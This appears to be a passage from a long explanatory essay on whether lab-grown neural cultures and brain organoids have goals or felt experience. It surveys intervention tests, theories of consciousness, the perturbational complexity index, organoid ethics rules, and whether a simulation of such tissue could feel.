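Wilson and colleagues call these high, intermediate and zero agency. But the same program moves from intermediate to zero in one step, which suggests that the number measures the program's situation more than the program itself. They also note that if empowerment took preferences into account, an animal that always went for the cheese would score zero throughout, because it would never choose anything else. At the symposium, Bergerot made the related criticism that empowerment shifts attention from goals to control.

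The version they use has to be calculated from the system's own beliefs about its actions, which researchers can read from a program but not yet from a culture. They could instead calculate how much control the game's rules allow. But that figure covers every possible pattern of actions rather than the ones a player produces, so it would be the same for a living culture, an empty chip and random noise connected to the same paddle. Fitting a model of beliefs and desires to the culture has a different problem. According to Wilson and colleagues, an active inference agent is always rational given its model, so odd behaviour means only that it has odd beliefs or preferences. If every style of play fits some model, a good fit is not evidence that the culture has desires.

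### Reversing, moving and devaluing

Passive recordings leave too many goals open, but interventions can eliminate some of them. Three changes to the Pong game would help to distinguish fixed wiring, a habit that feedback has shaped, and a planner that consults a goal:

| Change to the game | Fixed wiring | Habit shaped by feedback | Planner with a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the "up" and "down" controls | Plays badly and stays bad | Recovers gradually | Recovers once it learns what the controls now do |
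| Give hits the feedback for misses, and misses the feedback for hits | Plays as before | Gradually learns to miss | Depends on whether its goal is the hit or the feedback |
| Make the feedback for hits unattractive outside the game, then test without feedback | Plays as before | Plays as before at first | Stops trying to hit at once |

Experimenters should swap the controls in the middle of a session, because a culture that starts each session afresh has no earlier learning to undo. The score also has to recover to above that of an empty chip, because a culture could return to that level just by losing its old habit, without learning the new controls. For some cultures, experimenters should briefly disconnect the controls and reconnect them unchanged, to check that the interruption itself does not impair performance.

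This test would need many balls because the DishBrain effect is small. If the swap lowered human cultures' score from 53 per cent of balls to the empty chips' 47 per cent, researchers would need about 940 balls before the swap and 940 after it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. Correlations between results from the same culture would raise that number.

To test which goal a system has, an experimenter can swap the feedback so that misses bring the brief burst and hits bring the random pulses. If the cultures learn to miss, they never had the goal of hitting the ball, and were instead pursuing or avoiding something in the stimulation. The simulated player whose intended state is hitting the ball should keep hitting it once it has learned the game. A program that only avoided unpredictable input should switch to missing, as the cultures would.

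The devaluation test comes from research on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for a certain food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive while the rat is away from the lever, for instance by letting it eat its fill. They return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so that it cannot learn anything new from pressing. If the rat presses less from the start, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with the food's current value to it, whereas if it presses as much as before, it is acting from habit.

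To do the same with a culture, researchers would first have to reduce the value of the burst that follows a hit, perhaps by repeatedly pairing it with random pulses while the paddle is disconnected. Control cultures would receive the same number of pulses, but with the burst and the random pulses unpaired, because heavy stimulation alone could worsen play. Then all the cultures would play without feedback. The test assumes that the burst had some value to begin with, which nobody has established, and that a culture's learning outlasts the break, which in DishBrain it apparently did not. The test is trivial for the simulated player, because its operators can delete the hit from its intended states, and the next move it calculates will no longer aim for the ball.

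## Signs of felt experience in neural tissue

A culture that passed the devaluation test would have something like a goal, but it might still feel nothing when random pulses followed a miss. Evidence of feeling has to come from elsewhere. Researchers have looked for it in the tissue's resemblance to animal brains, in theories of what makes a brain conscious, and in electrical activity that accompanies consciousness in people. All of this evidence is based on brains whose owners can report or show what they feel, and it is unclear how much of it applies to tissue in a dish.

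### Comparing tissue with animal brains

People have good reason to think that mice feel pain, because mice have much the same nerve endings, brain regions and chemical messengers as humans, and they guard their wounds when injured. The argument from analogy extends this reasoning to neural tissue, which resembles a mouse's brain in some respects and so may share its capacity to feel. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that the shared features are responsible for feeling.

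| | DishBrain culture | Brain organoid | Mouse brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Up to about a million | Usually 2 to 3 million, tens of millions in the largest | About 68 million, 14 million of them in the cortex |
| Cell types | A few cortical types | Several, depending on how biologists guide it | More than 300 subclasses of neuron |
| Architecture | A flat layer without brain regions | Local patterning, no complete brain | Many connected regions, including a brainstem |
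| Inputs | Eight independently controlled stimulation sites | Usually none | All the senses, including nerve endings that detect damage |
| Body | None | None | Complete |

*Beyond mimicry*, which proposes ways to assess intelligence in artificial systems, gives the usual estimate for organoids, and Wood and colleagues give the upper one. The New York Times (2025) described organoids of up to two million cells, the oldest seven years old.

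The number of neurons is the least informative row. A honeybee's brain and a DishBrain culture each have roughly a million neurons but little else in common. About four fifths of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, yet people born without one are conscious. Milford and colleagues conclude that the type and arrangement of neurons matter more than the total.

Organoids are becoming arranged more like brains. The Transmitter's *Polarized cortical organoids mimic brain's regional layout* (2026) describes organoids whose gene activity shifts from front to back as it does in the cortex of a second-trimester fetus. This weakens the objection that organoid tissue is disorganised. But gene activity only indicates which region the cells are turning into, and an organoid can begin to form several cortical regions without the connections that make them work together.

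The missing inputs matter more for pain. A cortical organoid has no nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage, so it lacks the first step of the process that leads to pain in an animal. Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford has joined four organoids into an assembloid that models the pathway carrying pain signals to the brain. In WBHM's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease*, the bioethicist Alta Charo says this network does not suffer because it lacks the circuits for emotional aversion. Some patients with brain damage can recognise a pain but no longer mind it, which supports her distinction between pain signals and suffering. Her conclusion assumes that aversion requires the circuits that produce it in an animal, which is plausible but impossible to check in an assembloid.

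Without a body, tissue also can't provide the behavioural evidence that persuades people that animals have feelings. An experimenter could create a substitute, such as a setup in which a culture's firing releases an anaesthetic after a burst of random pulses. If the culture learned to release it, this would resemble an injured animal giving itself painkillers. But an anaesthetic directly dampens the activity that the pulses cause, so ordinary stimulation avoidance might explain the learning.

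The human origin of the cells adds little to the analogy. If an organoid grown from human skin cells had experiences, there would be no reason to expect them to be like a person's, because it lacks a person's body and the rest of a person's brain. These differences do not prove that the tissue feels nothing. Many scientists think octopuses feel pain, although an octopus's brain is built quite differently from a mammal's. But the scientists base that view largely on behaviour, which tissue in a dish does not have.

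### What the main theories require

A theory of consciousness could specify which features of a brain matter for felt experience. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, such as those for memory, evaluation and movement. Montoya and Montoya (2023), in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, applied this theory and several others to the DishBrain cultures. They credit the cells with a simple motor system and perhaps a minimal form of attention, but no long-term memory or system of values, so there would be almost no specialised systems to receive a broadcast.

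Wood and colleagues think organoids may come closer to broadcast, because activity spreads across wide networks in them. But broadcast also requires that the activity deliver particular content to systems that could use it. A generalised epileptic seizure spreads through most of the cortex, yet the person loses consciousness. A burst in which every cell of a culture fires together is more like a seizure than a broadcast, because it delivers no such content.

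Higher-order theories are stricter, holding that a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. They link this ability to the prefrontal cortex. Some organoids contain scattered cells with the chemical markers of prefrontal cortex, but these cells do not yet function as the adult region does. There is no evidence that any culture represents its own states. Montoya and Montoya agree that these theories do not predict consciousness in the culture, but do not rule out a very basic form of it.

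Integrated information theory is far more permissive. It identifies consciousness with Φ (phi), a measure of how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. In the early version that Montoya and Montoya use, Φ is the amount of information that passes between the two halves of a system when it is divided at its weakest link. Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. Separating them loses one bit in each direction, so Φ is 2 bits. If each switch copies only its own last position, separating them loses nothing and Φ is zero.

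Montoya and Montoya argue that the Pong culture could be conscious because its Φ is above zero. They infer the nonzero Φ from the cells' firing rates, their responses to stimulation and their improvement at the game. None of these is a measure of Φ, since two unconnected cells can both fire rapidly and respond to pulses. The culture's Φ probably is above zero, because its cells affect one another, but the Φ of the two switches is also above zero.

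Nobody can calculate the exact Φ of a neural culture, because the calculation requires comparing the ways the culture can be divided. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide a system of n elements into two parts, which is 511 for ten cells and more than 10²⁹ for a hundred. Under the theory, only the set of elements with the highest Φ is conscious, so even a supporter would not know whether the whole culture was conscious or only a small cluster inside it.

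Affect-based accounts tie pleasant and unpleasant feeling to the needs of a body. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms holds that an animal feels unpleasure when a vital quantity such as temperature drifts from its proper level, and pleasure as it returns. On his account, consciousness arises in the upper brainstem, which monitors these needs and keeps the rest of the brain awake, while the cortex supplies much of the detail. DishBrain's neurons are cortical, so on this account the culture lacks the part of the brain most important for consciousness.

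Milford and colleagues apply Solms's theory to DishBrain because the theory and the DishBrain team both use the free energy framework. Solms describes unpleasure as rising uncertainty, which suggests that unpredictable pulses might feel bad. Milford and colleagues count the ball's position as an external state that the culture predicts and the electrical feedback as an internal one. But both signals come from the same electrodes, and the feedback doesn't track anything the cells are known to need. The culture therefore lacks the kind of internal state that Solms's theory is about. Milford and colleagues themselves doubt that a million neurons are complex enough for consciousness.

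Conclusions about a culture depend heavily on which theory of consciousness is right, and the evidence does not yet favour one. Bernstein Network's *Rethinking consciousness* describes how the Cogitate Consortium tested predictions of global workspace theory and integrated information theory in the same experiment. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, challenged core assumptions of both. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. Even if one of them clearly won, researchers would still have to show that the feature it identifies is enough for consciousness in tissue that lacks the rest of a brain.

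### The dispute over organoids

In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (2024), the philosophers James Croxford and Tim Bayne try to avoid choosing a theory of consciousness by proposing two constraints that any adequate theory should respect. The constraints are that consciousness depends on embodiment and on representation, meaning that a conscious creature's states are about something. An organoid that has never received a signal from the world or acted on it seems to fail both, so they conclude that disembodied organoids are not plausible candidates for consciousness.

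Wood and colleagues cite dreams as evidence that experience can continue without outside input. But dreams may depend on the dreamer's years of sensing and moving, a history an organoid doesn't have. Croxford and Bayne's argument is narrower than their paper's title suggests, though. DishBrain's cells received signals about a ball and moved a paddle, so anyone who extends the argument to them has to say how much input and action is enough for experience.

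Another objection is that only a whole subject can be conscious, so it is a mistake to attribute consciousness to a piece of brain. In an interview with Undark (2025), the philosopher Matthew Owen discusses this view alongside the rival view that consciousness consists of certain patterns of brain activity, which an organoid might share. The whole-subject view is a good reason not to say that a person's visual cortex sees. It is a weaker reason not to call an organoid conscious, because an organoid is not part of any animal. Supporters of the view would still have to establish the disputed point that an organoid is not a subject in its own right.

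The case for taking organoid consciousness seriously rests mainly on how organoids develop. Heart organoids start to beat on their own once they are mature enough, and Wood and colleagues see no principled reason why consciousness, alone among brain functions, should fail to appear as brain organoids mature. They add that biologists once doubted that the processes of human brain development could occur outside an embryo, but these processes do occur in organoids.

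The comparison with hearts is weak because single heart muscle cells can beat in a dish, while most of these theories hold that consciousness needs much more than a piece of cortex. An organoid also may not keep maturing, since most have no blood supply to support further growth.

The developmental argument succeeds against the claim that organoids could never be conscious, a claim for which sceptics have little evidence. Wood and colleagues restrict the argument to assembloids and organoids with several brain regions, so it gives no reason to think that a flat layer of cortical neurons feels anything now.

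### Recordings from organoids

Organoids are electrically active even without stimulation. UCSB's *What the Tiny Cluster of Brain Cells in My Lab Are Telling* describes recording signals from an organoid about the size of a grain of quinoa, using more than 26,000 electrodes spread over about two square millimetres. According to Milford and colleagues, after only two and a half months of growth, cortical neurons resemble those of a fetus at 19 to 24 weeks. They also report that ten-month-old cortical organoids fire three to four times a second and produce gamma, alpha and delta waves, which also occur in working human brains.

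In the best-known result, from 2019, a team at the University of California, San Diego found coordinated waves in organoids. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* compares them with the brain waves of premature babies. The team had trained a program to estimate premature babies' ages from their electroencephalogram (EEG), the electrical activity recorded at the scalp, and then applied it to organoids. The program used timing, such as how often bursts of activity occur and how long the pauses between them last. Tissue can match a baby in these respects without having a baby's brain regions or connections. It is also uncertain when babies born so early become conscious, so even a perfect match would leave open whether the organoid was conscious.

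Rhythms alone are poor markers of consciousness. Delta waves are typical of deep sleep, when people usually report no experience, and researchers have recorded gamma waves in anaesthetised cats. If these waves occur in both conscious and unconscious brains, finding them in an organoid shows mainly that its neurons have formed a working network.

Stimulating an organoid is more informative than only recording from it, because the researcher can follow how the activity spreads. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) does this with focal stimulation and dense electrode arrays. According to the paper, it is unclear whether organoids perform any structured, distributed computation beyond firing in synchrony. The paper also reports that responses weakened under repeated stimulation, which is ordinary adaptation and not a sign of feeling.

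### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, applies the same idea to people. Clinicians use it to assess patients with brain injuries who may be conscious but unable to respond. A magnetic coil sends a brief pulse through the skull, and EEG electrodes record the brain's response. Software turns the response into a grid, with one row for each place in the cortex and one column for each moment, and enters a 1 wherever the response is stronger than background noise and a 0 everywhere else. It then measures how far it can compress the grid:

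PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H)

Here L is the number of entries in the grid and c is the number of distinct patterns that the compression finds. H is the entropy of the entries, which depends on the proportion of 1s. The formula compares the grid with a random one that has the same proportion of 1s, so a highly repetitive grid scores close to 0 and a random one scores about 1. The software must therefore remove background noise first, or the noise would look like complexity.

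*Integrated information theory* (2026), a review of the theory that inspired the perturbational complexity index (PCI), explains that during deep sleep and anaesthesia, the brain's response to a pulse stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode. In conscious people, the response spreads further and differs from place to place. PCI does not calculate Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, and other theories can explain the same result, so a person can accept PCI as a marker of consciousness without accepting integrated information theory.

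Casarotto and colleagues calibrated PCI in 2016 on 150 people who could report, either at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. The team then tested patients who could not report. The index was above the cut-off in 36 of 38 who showed minimal signs of consciousness, and in 9 of 43 who were awake but showed none. Those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, or their scores may have been false positives. The scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, even though the team designed the test for human brains like these.

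Milford and colleagues expect that DishBrain has too few neurons for a high score on the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They point out that infants score differently from adults on similar tests, so nobody would know how to interpret a culture's score. Researchers have since adapted the index to cultures. A review, *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025), cites the 2021 study *Spontaneous and perturbational complexity in cortical cultures*, in which researchers gave cultures carbachol, a drug that mimics one of the chemicals that keep a brain awake. The cells' spontaneous activity became markedly more complex, but PCI rose only moderately. The corresponding increase is larger in intact brains and slices of cortex.

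The result for slices is a problem for using PCI as a test of sentience. Few people think a slice of cortex becomes conscious when a researcher adds a drug. If the slice feels nothing, its higher score reflects a change in how the tissue responds to a pulse, and a higher score in an organoid might reflect the same change.

The cut-off of 0.31 can't be applied to a chip either, because the score depends on the kind of pulse, the number of electrodes and how the software removes noise. The calibration also compared different states of brains that were all capable of consciousness, so a score above the cut-off doesn't establish that a chip is conscious when we don't know whether it can be.

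### How much a marker could show

If the prior probability that a tissue is sentient were 1 per cent, a figure invented for illustration, finding a marker ten times as likely in sentient tissue as in other tissue would raise it to about 9 per cent by Bayes' theorem. A marker only twice as likely would raise it to about 2 per cent.

In people, researchers could estimate this ratio for PCI by counting high scores among those who reported experiences and among those who reported none. They can't make either count for neural tissue, because no tissue is known to have experiences or to lack them. Choosing a ratio of ten instead of two is therefore a judgement about which theory to trust, however precise the recordings are.

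Researchers could still set an upper limit on the ratio of a marker's probability in sentient tissue to its probability in tissue that feels nothing. The first probability can't be more than 1, so the ratio can't be more than 1 divided by the second. If 50 of 100 brain slices showed the marker, and everyone agreed that slices feel nothing, the ratio would be at most 2. If 10 of 100 did, it would be at most 10. Laboratories could make these counts now, using slices, very small cultures and anaesthetised tissue, and discard markers that turn up too often. A supporter of integrated information theory might not agree that a slice feels nothing, and would then reject the limit.

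Several markers are stronger evidence than one only if they are at least partly independent. Two independent markers, each ten times as likely in sentient tissue as in non-sentient tissue, would raise the probability of sentience from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. But synchronised firing, gamma waves and complex responses may all appear because the same synapses have matured, in which case the second and third markers add little evidence.

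In an article published on 11 November 2026 in a special issue of *Neuron*, Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France proposed an experimental framework for testing whether organoids are conscious. According to Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, Melloni does not think current organoids are conscious but thinks future ones could conceivably be, and she wants scientists to work out the tests now. It is better to choose the tests first, because people who choose a test after seeing the recordings can pick one that gives the answer they expect. The most persuasive test would specify in advance which results count against consciousness and include tissue that should fail.

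### Acting before the question is settled

Regulators have to decide what to allow without knowing how likely a system is to be sentient. Birch proposes that they ask whether the system is a sentience candidate. To qualify, it must have a realistic possibility of being sentient, and there must be enough evidence for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions against them.

The need for such evidence is a serious obstacle for neural cultures. People can say a good deal about what would harm an octopus. Nobody knows whether a culture that could feel would find random pulses, rapid bursts or silence unpleasant, so a careful laboratory would not know which to avoid. A layer of cortical neurons does not meet Birch's brainstem criterion. This criterion has a practical advantage, because an ethics committee can apply it before anyone builds an assembloid with a working brainstem.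 But it favours theories that place feeling in the brainstem, and a supporter of integrated information theory would consider it too strict.

Milford and colleagues ask for precautions sooner. They apply four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers necessary for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself that makes the experience its own, have preferences that can be frustrated, and be unable to distance itself from the bad state that results. They find no clear evidence that DishBrain suffers, but nothing that rules it out. Until scientists agree on how to measure consciousness, Milford and colleagues want limits on the number and type of neurons in such research, its uses and the length of experiments.

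This argument relies on a low standard for what counts as possible. For example, Milford and colleagues suggest that the culture might have a rudimentary self-model because self-models help organisms adapt and the culture adapts, but bacteria adapt too. Requiring precautions whenever nobody can rule out suffering would mean requiring them for almost any living tissue. Kagan and colleagues have opposed restrictions because research on organoids may bring large benefits. Weighing those benefits against the risk of suffering requires at least a rough estimate of its likelihood, which Milford and colleagues do not give. The argument is stronger for precautions that require little effort, such as ending an experiment once researchers have answered its question.

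On 29 April 2025, China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee published national ethical guidelines for research on human organoids. Zhou, Lei and Han (2025), in *Charting bioethical frontiers*, write in one passage that the guidelines impose real-time EEG monitoring and limits on complexity, but later explain that for brain organoids they only require stronger ethical review and "dynamic monitoring of consciousness risks", without numerical thresholds.

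The commentators propose their own thresholds. They suggest closer review when an organoid produces strong, synchronised gamma waves of 60 to 100 cycles a second for more than about three seconds. They would also require evidence from the tissue's genes, structure and network activity before the strictest measures apply, because organoid signals are noisy and false alarms could end valuable research. That evidence would show that the tissue is mature, not that it feels. This is tolerable in a rule that triggers a review, since a false alarm then takes up some of a committee's time, but it would be a poor basis for destroying tissue or banning an experiment.

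International rules are at an earlier stage. Stanford's *Report from the 2025 Asilomar Conference* (2026) describes a November 2025 meeting where scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers discussed how to monitor research on neural organoids, assemblies of them and transplants. Melloni, who attended, supports an international body to regulate the field.

Transplants raise a separate question, because the host animal can already feel. *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (The Transmitter, September 2026) describes mice that carried human brain tissue in place of missing cortex, which could help researchers study human brain development and conditions such as autism. The dispute is about whether the human tissue might change what the mouse feels. The animal might feel pain more intensely or in new ways. But a graft that becomes part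 of the mouse's brain does not add a second subject, and human neurons in a mouse's body would not necessarily produce human-like experiences.

Researchers can investigate feeling better in mice with grafts of human neural tissue than in a dish, because mice have behaviour to observe. They could compare these mice with mice given grafts of mouse tissue, and check whether the two groups differ in how they guard wounds or seek painkillers. Similar behaviour would not prove that the animals feel the same, but a marked difference would be a reason to change how laboratories treat them.

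The Chinese guidelines require strict control of the proportion of human cells in such animals but set no maximum. Zhou, Lei and Han propose a limit of 0.1 per cent after birth, but its effect depends on whether the percentage applies to the whole body or only the brain. A mouse has roughly ten billion cells, estimated from its weight, so a whole-body limit would allow ten million human cells. A normal mouse cortex has about 14 million neurons, so a mouse could stay within that limit even if most of those neurons were human. The mouse brain has about 100 million cells, so a limit on the brain alone would allow only about 100,000 human cells.

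## Whether a simulation could feel what it simulates

Suppose scientists are persuaded by some marker that a neural culture feels something. Programmers then write a program that responds to any stimulation with the same spikes as the culture. If the culture's responses were the evidence that it feels, the program appears to provide the same evidence.

Whether responses that suggest sentience in a neural culture also suggest it in a simulation depends on why they counted as evidence. The same marker can be stronger evidence of sentience in tissue than in software. If a culture learned to release an anaesthetic, the behaviour would be some evidence of sentience because injured animals do much the same thing, using similar cells. A program simulating the culture would do it because its programmers had copied a culture. Treating the program's behaviour as the same evidence requires assuming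 that the program also has whatever makes the culture feel.

### Copying behaviour and copying organisation

Functionalists have a reason to make that assumption, because they hold that a mental state depends on what a system does, whatever its material. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) explains in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that what a system does includes how its internal states cause one another, as well as its inputs and outputs. Computational functionalists add that the relevant activity is computation, so they think running the right program is enough for consciousness.

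Most functionalists would therefore want to know how the program produces its outputs. It might be a giant table that lists the right spikes for every possible history of stimulation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), which defends a form of functionalism, denies that an observer can make a lookup table conscious by mapping it onto a mind. Nobody could build such a table, because with eight stimulation sites, each on or off every ten milliseconds, a single second allows 2⁸⁰⁰ histories, or about 10²⁴¹. A real program would have to generate the spikes by some internal process, but that process need not resemble the culture's.

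The Pong program of Friston and colleagues has a loop of 40 hidden states and nothing that corresponds to a cell. Even if it played exactly like a culture, functionalism would give little reason to think it shared the culture's feelings. A neuron-by-neuron simulation has a counterpart for every cell and connection, so the functionalist case for shared feelings applies to it much more directly.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

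The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for that case in 1995. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would. The other neurons still receive the same signals, so the person speaks and acts as before. The surgeons continue until the whole brain is silicon.

If silicon cannot support experience, the person's experience must have disappeared during the replacement, either suddenly or gradually. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron ended the experience. If it faded instead, then halfway through, the person would have had dim experiences while sincerely describing vivid ones, with nothing wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers concludes that the experience would survive.

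According to Seth, the philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question. If experience depends on the material, it would change during the operation, and the person might not notice. Other critics doubt that the devices could behave like neurons. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Seth also cites evidence that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties a cell's firing to its metabolism. These details make a faithful copy much harder to build, and perhaps impossible in practice, but they do not show that a copy that included them would feel nothing.

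The argument is weaker for cultures than for people. It starts with someone who is undoubtedly conscious and relies on the conflict between their fading experience and their unchanged reports. A culture makes no reports, and nobody knows whether it has any experience that could fade. At most, the argument supports the conclusion that if a culture feels something, a sufficiently exact silicon copy would too.

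### One standard for every material

*The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* (Rouleau and Levin, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the surgery. A function is multiply realisable if different mechanisms can perform it. Both machines and organisms can perform computations, for example. Rouleau and Levin point to organisms without neurons that anticipate rewards and avoid stimuli they have learned to associate with harm. They argue that everyone already relies on behaviour to judge whether others are sentient, because nobody can observe another being's experience directly. They want researchers to apply the same behavioural standard to every system, whatever its origin or composition, and they cite the letter against the DishBrain paper as an example of "gatekeeping".

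Rouleau and Levin's evidence makes a good case for learning, which researchers define by what a system does. A program that changes its behaviour in the right way has learned. Sentience is different, and Rouleau and Levin acknowledge that it is uniquely difficult to detect. They show that many materials can support behaviour associated with minds, but they have no confirmed case of experience in a material other than nervous tissue. A single standard for all systems can also take into account how they produce their behaviour. For example, a doctor can treat a patient's groan differently from a recording of the same groan without being prejudiced.

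In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if two systems both learn flexibly, use language, represent themselves and cooperate in sophisticated ways, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that only one is conscious. That seems right for systems with these abilities, but a neural culture that hits a few more balls than a chip without cells shows none of them. It therefore gives us no strong presumption of consciousness to extend to a program that simulates it.

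### Storms and calculators

The philosopher John Searle objected that a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) explains the underlying distinction between a simulation, which reproduces the formal structure of a process, and an instantiation, which is a real case of it. Searle denied that running a program could be enough for consciousness, whatever machine ran it, but he did not claim that only biological tissue could be conscious.

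Functionalists reply that some simulations are real cases of what they simulate. A reader commenting on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds and multiplies, since addition needs only the right operations, unlike a storm, which needs water. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) makes the same contrast with photosynthesis. A simulated leaf makes no glucose because the chip lacks a leaf's chemical organisation, but this doesn't settle whether consciousness also depends on chemistry.

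Each side chooses examples that suit it. Searle's storm persuades people who already think feeling is like wetness, and the calculator persuades those who think it is like arithmetic. Another reply to Searle is that the storm would feel wet to a simulated person inside the simulation. Seth rightly answers that this assumes a simulated person can feel, which is the point in dispute.

The distinction does settle some questions about cultures. If a culture is sentient in the thin sense of adapting its responses to stimuli, a program that accurately simulates it and receives the same stimuli is sentient in that sense too. The same is true of choosing actions by their predicted consequences, provided that the program makes the predictions, so only the question of felt experience remains open.

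### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on life. Seth uses "biological naturalism" to mean the view that only living systems, though not necessarily all of them, are conscious. The argument begins with the idea that brains perceive by predicting their inputs and correcting the errors. Some of these predictions are about the body and help regulate it and keep it alive. Individual cells also maintain themselves, constantly rebuilding their parts and boundaries. Seth uses the free energy principle to connect this self-maintenance with perception, and concludes that what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is.

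*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that Seth treats biological naturalism as a claim about what is necessary for consciousness. A neural culture meets the condition because its cells are alive, but that does not show that it feels anything. A program on an ordinary computer does not meet it, however well the program matches the culture. On this view, evidence that the culture feels something would not be evidence that the program does.

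Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, accepts that biology matters but rejects Seth's argument for why. A male funnel-web spider could keep its life predictable by staying in its den, but then it would never mate. A coral releases its eggs and sperm into the sea and never senses whether the timing was good. In both cases, the animal's action serves reproduction, whether or not it makes later sensations more predictable. If Godfrey-Smith is right, a culture's aversion to unpredictable pulses, even if experiments confirmed it, would not link the culture to what matters about living things.

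Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that the view faces a different problem, because engineers could build many of the properties Seth mentions, such as continuous dynamics, precise timing and self-maintenance, into machines. Biological naturalists who name one of these as the key to consciousness may have to accept conscious machines, but if they keep switching to whatever property machines still lack, they have no stable theory. Seth partly accepts conscious machines, allowing that a machine could be conscious if it were in some relevant sense alive. But without an account of that sense, we can't use the theory to classify borderline devices.

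*Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, argues that work on hybrids and very simple systems makes it unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on which materials can support consciousness. *Steam-engine naturalism* overstates Seth's claim by describing it as a refutation of the possibility of artificial consciousness. Seth admits that the argument has gaps and could be partly or wholly wrong.

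Seth also points out that every known conscious system is alive. This is weak evidence that life is the crucial feature, because every known conscious system also has neurons and evolved. A neural culture is alive and has neurons, as conscious animals do, but it has never had a body, so we can't tell from this observation whether to group it with them.

### When the hardware decides

Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another. This gives another reason to distinguish the culture from the program, one that does not depend on the culture being alive. An ordinary computer can simulate two switches that copy each other by storing two numbers and having its processor swap them. The numbers change as the switches would, but neither acts directly on the other. Under the theory, any consciousness in the computer would depend on the causal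 structure of its processor and memory, which may be much the same when it runs a spreadsheet.

A neuron-by-neuron simulation on a laptop would therefore not inherit the culture's consciousness, but a device with physical artificial neurons that acted on one another as the cells do might. Seth notes that there is nothing special about life under this theory.

The philosopher Wanja Wiese (2024) makes a similar distinction using the free energy principle in *Artificial consciousness*. Wiese grants for the sake of argument that the right neural computation is enough for consciousness, and asks whether a digital simulation of it would be too. In a living system, the states that encode probabilities about the outside world influence one another directly. In a conventional computer, the processor fetches a value from memory, calculates a new one and writes it back, so one simulated neuron affects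 another only through these steps. Wiese proposes that this difference in causal flow can distinguish simulating consciousness from instantiating it. In Seth's summary, the system's computational dynamics have to match its physical dynamics.

Engineers can check this condition, and a machine of the right design could meet it. But Wiese still needs a reason why feeling should depend on direct causal flow. The free energy principle does not provide one, since it also applies to things that presumably feel nothing, such as drops of oil.

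The main positions lead to different answers about whether evidence that a culture feels would carry over to a machine:

| View | Program that matches only inputs and outputs | Neuron-by-neuron simulation on an ordinary computer | Physical artificial neurons wired like the culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behavioural standard (Rouleau and Levin) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functionalism about internal organisation | No | Yes, if it includes enough detail | Yes, if they include enough detail |
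| Integrated information theory | No | No | Possibly |
| Wiese's proposal | No | No | Possibly |
| Biological naturalism (Seth) | No | No | Only if the device is in some sense alive |

Behavioural experiments could not distinguish between the views in the lower rows and functionalism, because the machines would behave identically whichever view was true. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) mentions this kind of complaint, that a theory based on causal structure is hard to test, and asks biological naturalists and functionalists to agree on standards of evidence.

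### Simulated worms and flies

These arguments assume a faithful copy, and nobody has made one of any nervous system. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at a chosen level of detail, whereas a "simulation" need only match the outputs. Checking whether a model is an emulation requires recordings from inside the animal, and no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any brain. Recordings from cultures are no more complete, and DishBrain could read about one electrode for every thousand cells.

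The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on its wiring and placed in simulated bodies now reproduce specific behaviours, including the worm's zigzag movement. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes moving small worm models onto a neuromorphic chip, whose design borrows from nervous systems. Running a model on such a chip would not obviously meet integrated information theory's criteria for consciousness, because each core updates many simulated neurons one after another.

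In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean off imaginary dust and then ate. The company's chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited achievement. The brain model had about 140,000 simplified neurons, connected according to a map of a real fly's brain. It sent a few signals, such as "turn" and "groom", to controllers that engineers had already trained to move the body like a fly. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal affected the body. The model largely lacked hunger, arousal, hormones and learning.

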